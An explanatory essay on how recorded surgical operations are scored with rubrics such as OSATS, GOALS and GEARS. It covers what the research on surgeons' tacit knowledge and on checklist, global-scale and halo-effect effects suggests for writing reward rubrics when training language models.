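# What video-based assessment of surgical skill teaches about specifying rewards from tacit expertise

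## How recorded operations are scored, and how a score can become a reward

In video-based assessment, raters judge a surgeon's performance from a recording of the operation, usually without knowing who the surgeon is. They assign a numerical score using a rubric, a written set of criteria that describes each level of performance. Surgical educators use these scores to assess trainees, and researchers have compared them with patients' later outcomes. Developers of artificial intelligence similarly convert people's judgments of a model's answers into a number, but they use it as a reward, which the model is trained to increase.

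Scoring surgery and specifying rewards both depend on experts who often recognize good work more easily than they can explain it. Surgeons have been trying to write down that kind of judgment since the 1990s, and their record of successes and failures is long enough to be useful to people specifying rewards.

### From apprenticeship to structured scoring

For about a century surgeons learned by apprenticeship. *FLS Simulator Training to Proficiency Improves Laparoscopic Performance in the Operating Room* (Sroka, 2009) describes the North American version as about five years of long hospital hours and growing responsibility, which was presumed to give trainees enough cases to become competent. Senior surgeons judged a trainee's technique largely from memory, on a form they filled in midway through a rotation or at its end. According to *Skill Acquisition, Assessment, and Simulation in Minimal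 Access Surgery* (Vergis and Steigerwald, 2018), some raters using such forms stay in the middle of the scale, others are harsh or lenient with everyone, and a general impression of the trainee affects the score on every item.

The other evidence of skill was the case log. A log records that a trainee took part in an operation but not how well they did it, and trainees vary a good deal in how many cases they need to become skilled. The remaining measures did not help much either. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) notes that written examinations test knowledge, operating time depends on many things besides skill, and rates of complications and death depend on the patients.

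Keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery made it hard to ignore that time served in training did not guarantee skill. After the first keyhole gallbladder removal in 1985, practicing surgeons rushed to learn the technique in weekend courses, and a high rate of bile duct injuries accompanied its spread. The surgeon works from a flat image on a monitor, with long instruments whose tips move in the opposite direction to the hand, so skill at open surgery does not automatically carry over. Trainees' hours were also shrinking, which made time served an even weaker guarantee of skill. American residents (surgeons in training) got an 80-hour weekly limit in 2003, and Moorthy and colleagues cite studies in which shorter hours and related changes had nearly halved the number of operations British trainees saw.

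Winckel, Reznick and colleagues in Toronto had already tried a more detailed approach. In *Reliability and construct validity of a Structured Technical Skills Assessment Form*, they tested a form with about 120 components of a procedure, which an examiner completed during the operation. The group then created the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), borrowing the format of an existing clinical examination in which candidates move between timed stations.

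Martin and colleagues reported the first trial in *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997). Twenty residents took the examination twice, once on live animals and once on bench models. Examiners graded them with a checklist of specific steps, a global rating scale of general qualities, and a pass or fail. *Testing technical skill via an innovative "bench station" examination* (Reznick, Regehr and colleagues, 1997) describes a two-hour examination in which 48 residents went through eight stations, with 48 surgeons as examiners. At typical stations, candidates had to close a skin incision, sew two ends of bowel together, or stop a hemorrhage from a large vein.

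In the trial by Martin and colleagues, the global ratings, unlike the checklists, separated residents by level of training. Surgeons now commonly use the name OSATS for the global scale alone. The examination also stayed in use in Toronto, where 133 first-year residents took an eight-station version between 2002 and 2012, according to *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency* (2017).

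### OSATS, GOALS and GEARS

The global scale of OSATS has seven items:

- respect for tissue
- economy of time and motion
- handling of instruments
- familiarity with the instruments and their names
- use of assistants
- flow of the operation and forward planning
- knowledge of the specific procedure

Raters score each of the seven items from 1 to 5, for a total between 7 and 35. Only levels 1, 3 and 5 have a written description, or anchor. For respect for tissue, a 1 means the surgeon often used unnecessary force or caused damage by misusing an instrument. A 3 means careful handling with occasional accidental injury, and a 5 means appropriate handling throughout, with very little damage. Raters must decide for themselves what a 2 or a 4 looks like. The wording doesn't refer to any particular operation, so the same sheet can be used for a bowel repair or a gallbladder operation.

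Because OSATS is so general, it leaves out some specific skills. Sroka points out that it has no item for dissecting in the correct layer of tissue, and none for depth perception or the use of both hands, which matter a great deal in keyhole surgery. *A global assessment tool for evaluation of intraoperative laparoscopic skills* (Vassiliou, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) introduced GOALS (Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills) to fill the gap. Its five items are depth perception, bimanual dexterity, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. It drops the separate OSATS items on the use of assistants and knowledge of instruments.

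Robotic surgery brought a further revision. Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues (2012), in *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills*, worked with expert robotic surgeons to break robotic operations into their basic elements, and tested the resulting scale, GEARS, on robot-assisted prostate removals. According to *Intraoperative Teaching in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Kieslich, Jardine and colleagues, 2026), GEARS adds a sixth item to those in GOALS, robotic control, which covers the instruments and the camera. It also replaces tissue handling with an item on the control of force, because a surgeon at a robot's console works without the sense of touch.

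Many more rubrics followed. Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues (2023), in *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, counted 41 video-based tools in 55 studies of keyhole surgery alone. Of these studies, 21 used global scales and 31 used tools specific to one procedure. A few counted errors instead, and three used software.

### One operation, from recording to score

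OSATS examiners originally watched the surgeon in person. Moorthy and colleagues saw two advantages in recordings: the examiner doesn't have to be in the operating room, and the surgeon's identity can be hidden. But a rater can hardly judge some items from a recording, such as how well the surgeon uses assistants or whether the surgeon knows the instruments by name.

*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the whole scoring process. The researchers used recordings of operations to remove a cancerous esophagus, each about three and a half hours long in full. They removed anything that identified the patient or the surgeon, then cut eight clips of at most ten minutes, one for each phase of the operation. Two experts scored every clip on four of the five GOALS items. The researchers left out the fifth,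 autonomy, because the recordings had no sound, so raters could not hear whether somebody was telling the surgeon what to do. They then averaged the two experts' scores.

Other teams take further precautions. In *Characterization of technical skill progress in a standardized rabbit model for training*, researchers labeled each video segment with a random number, and four experts rated the segments in random order so that they couldn't tell early attempts from late ones. The three raters in *Validation of a novel virtual reality simulation system* first scored some performances together and discussed their differences until they roughly agreed on how to use the scale.

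Here is an invented scoresheet for one clip, with three raters and the four remaining GOALS items.

| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth perception | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Bimanual dexterity | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Tissue handling | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 |
| **Total (out of 20)** | **14** | **17** | **12** | **14.33** |

The surgeon's score for the clip is 14.33, close to the real experts' mean of 14.34 in the esophagus study, but the raters' totals span five points. Rater B gives the highest or joint highest mark on every line and Rater C the lowest or joint lowest. This could mean that B is lenient, that C is strict, or that one of them noticed something the others missed. Without Rater C, the same ten minutes of surgery would have scored 15.5. Measures of inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters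 score the same performance, help estimate how much of such a spread is error.

Someone also has to choose which footage the raters see. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed seven studies that compared scores with patients' results. In most of them, the surgeons picked their own representative video, and the number of raters ranged from one to more than ten. A clip can also miss the minute in which something went wrong. Watching the full operation avoids that problem but takes up scarce expert time. Ketel and colleagues' nine experts took three and a half months to rate 64 clips and eight whole operations, with two experts rating each. This is why there is interest in automated scoring and in crowd workers (paid online raters with no surgical training).

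### Rewards, reward models and rubric rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces several answers to the same question. Some procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or by running tests on the code. But somebody has to judge whether an explanation of a diagnosis is clear and suitably cautious, and the reward has to come from that judgment.

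One route is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called labelers look at two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score, r. The usual formula, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), links scores to choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

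If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two points ahead, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these predictions fit the labelers' choices as well as possible. The reward model then replaces the labelers, scoring large numbers of answers that no person has read. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants.

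A reward model returns only a number, so it is difficult to find out why one answer scored higher than another. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists this among the main reasons for the turn to rubric rewards. With these, a model grades each answer against written criteria, and a developer can see which criteria the answer met.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each question in the medical training set has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, if a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that missed only the optional one would get 2.6 / 2.9, or about 0.90.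 *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, under which the same answer would get 3/4, or 0.75, so the choice of weights is a judgment about what matters.

Training then repeats a cycle in which the model writes 16 answers to a question, the judge model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the model toward the answers that scored higher than the rest of their group. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small run of this kind raised the average share of expert-written criteria that answers met from 0.756 to 0.795, measured on the same 81 questions used to choose which version of the model to keep.

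Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and having it return a single rating from 1 to 10. This rating is closer to the global rating scales used in surgical assessment, while their weighted sum resembles a surgical checklist.

### How the two line up

The comparison between surgery and AI rests on five pairs.

| Surgery | Training a model |
|---|---|
| Recorded performance | Model's answer |
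| Rater | Labeler, or the model that grades in a labeler's place |
| Rubric | Specification of the reward |
| Averaged score | Reward |
| Patient's outcome | What the developer really wants |

Some of the pairs fit loosely. Surgical experts typically write the rubric and, in most studies, also apply it. Gunjal and colleagues had one language model write the medical rubrics from reference answers and another apply them, so experts did neither step directly. OSATS also uses the same seven items for every operation, whereas each medical question has its own rubric.

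The last pair matters most. Surgeons score technique partly because outcomes depend on much besides the surgeon's hands and can take a long time to appear. Moorthy and colleagues note that a badly performed cancer operation may not be detected until the disease returns years later. Still, hospitals can count deaths, leaks and repeat operations, and researchers can test whether skill scores predict them. This is a test of outcome validity, and Woods and colleagues think a skill score means little until it has been done. Developers seldom have such outcome data. Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Those criteria are a second rubric and don't measure whether patients recovered.

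Using a score as a reward also changes the model being scored, whereas a surgeon's skill is the same just after a rating as it was before. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model learns any faults in the scoring along with the expertise.

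## What expert surgeons know but do not say

A reward can contain only as much expertise as experts pass on, whether they write criteria or choose between answers. Surgeons leave out a good deal when they explain their work, and they may be unable to explain some of it. Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person uses to act or judge but does not, or cannot, put into words.

The word "uses" excludes habits that work only by luck. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody could build one from written sources alone. Some builders made one electrical lead short enough without knowing that its length mattered, because they had copied a machine that worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's later theory, casts doubt on whether this was knowledge, since nobody was responding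 to the length of the lead. The same test applies to a surgeon's habits. Suppose a surgeon holds an instrument in a way that protects a nearby blood vessel. If they would change their grip when the vessel lay elsewhere, they know something, even if they have never mentioned it; otherwise the grip is just a lucky habit.

### Performing, recognizing and stating

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), began with skills such as cycling. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually can't explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. In Polanyi's account, the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal knowing) and relies on an awareness of the small muscular acts of balancing (subsidiary knowing). People can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on. They can't easily find out by looking inward, because a cyclist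 who turned full attention to the muscles could no longer ride.

Polanyi found the same pattern in recognition. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, but their description of it would fit millions of others. The British police of his day had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and the picture a witness assembled from them was still only one clue among others. Recognition can also depend on movement, as when the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only in a film of him walking. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis was similar, since a student who has memorized the symptoms of a disease still has to learn at the bedside how to apply that knowledge.

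Someone may be able to perform well, recognize good performance or state what makes it good without being able to do all three. Cyclists can ride without being able to say how they do it, and a student who can list the signs of a disease from a textbook may not recognize them in a patient. Surgeons can even perform well without noticing some of what they do. For *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment*, Kneebone and Woods (2014) had two retired surgical teams re-enact gallbladder removals of the 1980s on a model containing a pig's liver and gallbladder. When the team members watched the recordings, they repeatedly noticed behavior they had been unaware of at the time and had not mentioned in earlier interviews, such as passing instruments before anyone asked.

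According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most academic philosophers think that knowing how to do something is largely independent of knowing facts about it. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to think his examples of tacit knowledge all share one pattern, and the same caution applies to surgeons' abilities. A surgeon who can't say how their fingers tie a knot may still be able to say what is wrong with somebody else's. Evidence about one ability therefore doesn't settle whether an expert has another, so experts who can recognize good surgery well enough to score a recording may not be able to state what it consists of, which they have to do to write a rubric.

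### Unsaid or unsayable

Polanyi's best-known statement of the idea is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that this could mean we can't tell it now or that we could never tell it. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, but replied that the performer had known those acts before anyone identified them. He added that a learner who has mastered all the separate acts must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

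Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, draws the line more sharply by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to his reviewers, Collins writes that it stays tacit "for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the learner needs to hear.
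- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks it is possible in principle to spell this out. Polanyi gave a formula relating a cyclist's speed and angle of imbalance to the curve they must steer, which no human can ride by but a robot with faster reactions might.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by sharing in the group's life. Collins sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee".

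In his example of the collective kind, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Surgical rubrics depend on judgments like this. On the OSATS scale, a 3 for respect for tissue allows occasional accidental injury, and surgeons presumably learn from other surgeons how much injury counts as occasional.

Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. So when a surgeon leaves something out, we can't tell from the omission alone whether they could have said it. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge*, between a weak form of tacit knowledge that medical experts could express but usually don't, and a strong form that they cannot express at all.

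### How much surgeons leave out

Researchers have measured these omissions with cognitive task analysis, a kind of structured interviewing that draws out the steps and decisions experts omit when they explain a task. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several ways to collect this information: watching experts at work, having them think aloud, questioning them about critical incidents, and using probe questions to jog their memory.

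The most detailed figures come from *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and then interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps, made up of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

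While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to do an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. They mentioned about 40% of the steps on the whole list. In the interviews, their initial free descriptions covered 44% of the list, and the interviewers' prompts raised this to 66%.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons knew they were being studied, had been told to think out loud and be as thorough as possible, and were all known in their department as outstanding teachers. Each surgeon first described the procedure freely, then went through interviews in which a researcher reviewed the recordings and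 asked about the surgeon's decisions. The team turned the answers into a checklist of 26 steps and a separate list of decisions, then checked how many of each the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Mentioned the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared three ways of having surgeons describe a procedure. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them. Only one, picked at random, had a structured interview based on cognitive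 task analysis. The surgeons working from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The instruments helped surgeons describe the steps more fully, but the interview produced a more complete and accurate description than the free accounts.

### What the omissions prove

Some writers take these gaps as evidence of unconscious knowledge. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do. The three surgical studies can't support a figure as general as the one *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* gives, which is that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of critical decisions to novices. Two of the studies had three experts each, and the third tested its interview method on only one surgeon, so the method's effect can't be separated from that surgeon's skill at explaining. The cricothyrotomy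 list had only five decisions, so forgetting one changes an expert's result by 20 percentage points.

The reference lists are a bigger problem, because they record what surgeons said. In the colonoscopy study, each missing step was later described by at least one of the same three surgeons. The cricothyrotomy list drew on interviews with other surgeons, who could evidently put the steps into words. Anything that no surgeon could describe was left off the lists, so no expert lost marks for omitting it. These studies therefore measure how much surgeons leave out of what they could say, and provide almost no evidence about knowledge they cannot put into words.

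The size of the gap also depends on who wrote the checklist. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for a colonoscopy, so they relied on experts at their own institution, and they acknowledge that other experts might have given different results. Their checklist includes obtaining consent, checking that the equipment works and lubricating the instrument. A surgeon might not mention these steps because they seem too obvious, which would make them what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

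In the cricothyrotomy interviews, prompting raised the average expert's count from 20 steps to 31, recovering 11 of the 26 they had missed at first. The experts could put these steps into words, but they either hadn't recalled them without a cue or hadn't thought them worth mentioning. Recordings can also act as cues. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers used video clips to question nine experts about coronary bypass operations and collected 137 separate items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. The knowledge recovered by such interviews also seems useful, since *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on them had a large benefit of about 0.87 standard deviations.

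There are still signs that interviews miss some of what surgeons know. The colonoscopy list includes determining how much you can push without causing harm, but not the answer, which a surgeon presumably feels through the instrument. Kneebone and Woods saw something similar when retired surgeons taught present-day trainees. The surgeons explained much that they had never mentioned while operating, but at times one would say "put your finger in here and do *this*" and demonstrate the move. Showing it may just have been quicker, but Kneebone and Woods think that some of these subtleties resisted description. These demonstrations are better evidence of knowledge that can't be put into words than any of the percentages are.

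### When the judge's standard is tacit

All of this concerns surgeons explaining how to operate, but Polanyi's account of faces suggests that a rater's standard can be tacit too. An expert watching a recording attends to the quality of the surgery while relying on many small cues, such as a hesitation or a tug on the tissue, and may not notice which of them determined the score.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues tested this kind of self-knowledge in family doctors. Thirty-five doctors each read 130 imaginary cases and rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers varied 13 facts across the cases, almost independently of one another, so that they could estimate statistically how much each fact affected each doctor's ratings. They then asked the doctors how much weight they had given each fact. The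 table compares the number of doctors who said a fact made them more likely to prescribe with the number whose ratings it raised by a statistically significant amount.

| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it counted (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed it (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
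| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were generally right when they said they had ignored a fact, but not reliably right when they said they had used one. The mismatch is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a fact can have some influence and still miss statistical significance. The finding in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* is also not settled, since *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients*, a study of the same kind of decision, found that doctors had good insight into their own strategies. Prescribing from a list of facts is also very different from watching an operation. A surgeon's cues aren't labelled, and I expect this makes them harder to report, though neither study tested that.

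An expert who writes down criteria can therefore leave out things they rely on and include things that barely affect their judgment. They may also give the criteria the wrong weights. If one of these doctors wrote a rubric and marked family history as important, a model would earn reward for something that the doctor's own ratings may have ignored. A reward model trained on the doctor's choices would have the opposite fault, because it would learn any neglect of family history too.

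It isn't obvious whether the stated policy or the unspoken judgment is better. Evans and colleagues thought the doctors knew that these risk factors mattered but couldn't weigh so many at once, and they recommended clear guidelines and decision aids. On that view, the stated policy was better. But when a surgeon judges how gently someone handles tissue, the unspoken judgment may well be better than the written criterion. A developer has to decide case by case whether a gap between the two reflects expertise the expert failed to state or a lapse the expert would want to correct.

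Asking for reasons might also disturb the judgment itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students judge strawberry jams, and those who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. But the students were not experts, and Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports that giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings in the same way. With surgeons, then, the more likely problem is a poor list of criteria.

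Experts may also write down personal habits as if they were rules. *How Do Thresholds of Principle and Preference Influence Surgeon Assessments* (2018) examines whether surgeons in one training program share the same principles and how each surgeon's line between principle and preference might affect their assessments. An expert working alone can't easily tell their own principles from their preferences.

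It is therefore better to question several experts about particular performances than to ask one for a list from memory. An interviewer can ask why a clip earned a 3 and what would have made it a 4, then check the answers against the expert's scores for other clips. Surgical societies already do part of this. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, two to four experts break recorded operations into steps and discuss the skills and risks in each. Their draft is then the basis for cognitive task analysis interviews.

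## Writing surgical judgment down as a rubric

After experts have described good surgery as fully as they can, someone has to turn the description into items that a rater can score. Whoever does this has to choose how finely to divide the performance, whether raters grade each item or mark it yes or no, and how to combine the scores. Surgeons have tried several combinations of these choices, sometimes on the same recordings, so we can compare the results.

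### Four designs and one stitch

Besides global rating scales such as OSATS, surgeons use three other main designs:

- With a checklist, the rater marks each of a list of observable actions as done or not done.
- With an error count, the rater goes through the recording and logs every mistake.
- With a procedure-specific tool, the rater judges the key steps of one particular operation.

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both a checklist and a global scale on simulated procedures. The checklists averaged 19 items and the global scales six. Error counts can be much more detailed. For *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, Sirajudeen, Boal and colleagues (2024) used a list of 20 error types and marked the frames where each error began and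 ended. Scoring 266 minutes of video took one rater about 100 hours.

Procedure-specific tools vary more, and some are really checklists. *Development and preliminary validation of a new task-based objective procedure-specific assessment* (Nikolian, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) divided keyhole hernia repair into eight items, including inserting the mesh and fixing it in place, and raters marked each as safe or unsafe. Global scales are the most common of the four types in robotic surgery. *Evaluation of objective tools and artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* counted 93 studies that used them, against 45 with procedure- or task-specific tools and 43 with error-based ones.

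An invented example shows how much the designs can differ. A trainee closes a small hole in the bowel with a single stitch. She needs three attempts to grasp the needle properly, then passes it through the tissue at a right angle. She loses sight of the needle once, pulls too hard and slightly tears the edge of the hole. She ties three neat knots, and the edges meet evenly. But the needle has also caught the opposite wall, so the stitch partly blocks the bowel.

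The checklist in the table below uses ten items from *Face-to-face versus distance learning of basic suturing skills in novice learners*, such as piercing at 90 degrees, tying each of three knots and causing no damage. The global score uses the four OSATS items that apply to a single stitch, and the errors come from the list by Sirajudeen and colleagues. The last row uses one made-up item in the safe-or-unsafe style.

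| Design | What the rater records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Everything done except avoiding damage | 9 out of 10 |
| Global rating scale | Respect for tissue 3, time and motion 2, handling of instruments 2, flow 3 | 10 out of 20 |
| Error count | Two repeated attempts, needle out of view, excessive force, tissue damage | 5 errors |
| Procedure-specific tool | Hole closed without narrowing the bowel? | Unsafe |

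The checklist score is high because the trainee eventually held the needle correctly, and a yes-or-no item can't record that it took three tries. Suppose an experienced surgeon placed a perfect stitch in one smooth movement but held the forceps in an unorthodox grip. She would also get 9 out of 10 on the checklist, though a global rater might give her 19 out of 20.

The error count records the fumbling, but it depends on what counts as one error. Another rater could reasonably find seven by also logging the bad angle of each failed grasp. Sirajudeen and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold and found about 46 errors per clip, with clips averaging five minutes. They cite an analysis that found a median of five errors per whole operation. A plain count also gives a clumsy movement the same weight as an injury. Poor instrument control and repeated attempts made up nearly half of the 2,507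 errors they counted, while tissue damage made up less than 5%.

Only the procedure-specific item records the blocked bowel. An expert using the global scale might notice the problem and take marks off somewhere, and Ilgen and colleagues list the ability to reflect potentially dangerous departures from good practice as an advantage of global ratings. But the global form has no line for a blocked bowel, so a reader of the scoresheet couldn't tell whether the surgeon lost marks for that or for being slow.

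### Checklists against global scales

Regehr and colleagues compared the two designs in a 1998 study. Fifty-three surgical residents with one to six years of training performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then a global scale, and the other used only the global scale.

The researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when separate scores rise and fall together, to measure how consistently residents performed across stations. Alpha was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for global ratings made after a checklist, and 0.85 for global ratings made alone. The researchers then tested how well the scores predicted a resident's level of training. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation, and adding the same examiners' global ratings raised this to 71%. The pattern was very similar for independent evaluations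 of how the simulated operations turned out. Completing a checklist first didn't make the global ratings any more reliable or valid.

One possible weakness is that level of training is only a stand-in for skill. If examiners knew which residents were senior, this could have influenced their general impressions more easily than their records of whether somebody tied a third knot. The result for the operations themselves is harder to explain this way, since other people judged them.

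The later review by Ilgen and colleagues was kinder to checklists. It covered 1,819 trainees, and the pooled reliabilities were:

| | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed about equally well with checklists and global scales. The global scales were more consistent from station to station, but this may be partly because examiners usually used the same global scale at every station but a different checklist at each. The figure for consistency between checklist items comes from only four studies. In most studies, the two designs separated trainees by level about equally well, and where one did better, it was usually the global scale. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar had 47 surgeons assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying with four tools,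 and reliability and validity were again most robust for the global scale.

Checklist and global scores had a correlation of 0.76 in the review, so each accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. That may overstate how much they have in common, because the same rater completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies. Many studies also deliberately mixed beginners with advanced trainees, and raters agree more easily about large differences than small ones.

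One reason a more detailed specification doesn't do better is that a yes-or-no mark doesn't record how well someone did each thing. Another is that many items are easy to pass. In *Face-to-face versus distance learning of basic suturing skills in novice learners*, both assessors passed more than 90% of the students on four of the ten items, including all three knots, so those items did little to distinguish between students.

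Ilgen and colleagues also warn that a checklist may reward thoroughness over the actions that better reflect competence. A beginner who completes every step scores higher than an expert who skips one because the case doesn't need it, even though knowing when to skip a step is part of the skill. A checklist could allow for this by stating when each step applies, but then someone would have to write down the expert's judgment about exceptions, which experts often leave out when they explain a procedure.

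Checklists can still be a good choice. A rater who doesn't know the operation well can use one more easily, and the trainee can see which step to work on. But yes-or-no items don't remove subjective judgment, because somebody had to decide which actions belonged on the list.

### One impression behind every item

A global scale with seven items may provide far fewer than seven pieces of information if raters first form an overall impression of the surgeon and then mark every item to match. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

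*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) demonstrated the effect with two staged interviews on videotape. The same college instructor, who had a European accent, acted warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Viewers of the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing, while viewers of the cold version found the same attributes irritating. His accent and looks had not changed, so the viewers' feelings about him must have altered their ratings.

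Surgical ratings have the pattern that a strong halo would produce. *Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills* used a modified GEARS scale with five items, and Cronbach's alpha across the items was 0.91 or 0.92 on each of three tasks. The standard formula converts this into an average correlation between items, where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation:

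alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five items and an alpha of 0.92, the average correlation between items, r, is about 0.70. If every pair of items had that correlation, a single underlying dimension would account for (1 + 4 × 0.70) / 5, or 76%, of the variation in the five items. The other 24% would have to include both random error and everything that distinguishes control of force from depth perception.

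Totals from different scales also correlate strongly. In *A Preliminary Investigation of General and Technique-specific Assessments*, the OSATS and GOALS totals of 14 participants had a correlation of 0.96, although each scale has items that the other lacks. Sirajudeen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between OSATS and a version of GEARS. OSATS had a weaker correlation of −0.44 with the number of errors on the same recordings, so more errors went with lower ratings, but the error count explained about a fifth of the variation in ratings. This comparison is limited because one person scored most of the videos and most of the surgeons were highly skilled, which leaves little variation to explain. Still, adding a second global scale seems to add much less information than using a different design, such as an error count.

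High correlations between scores for different skills may reflect real ability rather than rater bias. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter on rating employees, distinguishes halo error from "true halo", which is when somebody really is good at everything. Surgeons who have done a thousand operations have probably improved at tissue handling, efficiency and using both hands together. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an experiment like Nisbett and Wilson's. For example, they could show raters two clips with identical tissue handling, with the surgeon working quickly in one and hesitantly in the other. If raters scored the tissue handling differently, that would be halo error.

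When the items are added up, random slips tend to cancel out, so a total of five items is steadier than any one of them. Halo error pushes every item in the same direction, so adding more items doesn't cancel it. It also raises Cronbach's alpha, so a rubric can look more reliable because its raters are biased. The total may still be a good measure of general skill, but it can't be treated as five separate checks, and neither can a reward built from criteria that a single judge marks all at once.

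Statistical weighting may not fix this. Watanabe, Madani and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric properties of the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS)*, analyzed 396 GOALS assessments and found that bimanual dexterity and efficiency separated stronger from weaker surgeons better than the other three items did. They suggested that weighting the items accordingly could make scores more accurate. But this kind of analysis estimates a surgeon's ability from the same ratings, so it gives more weight to items that follow the overall impression most closely. Tissue handling would get less weight, though a patient might care about it more than about efficiency.

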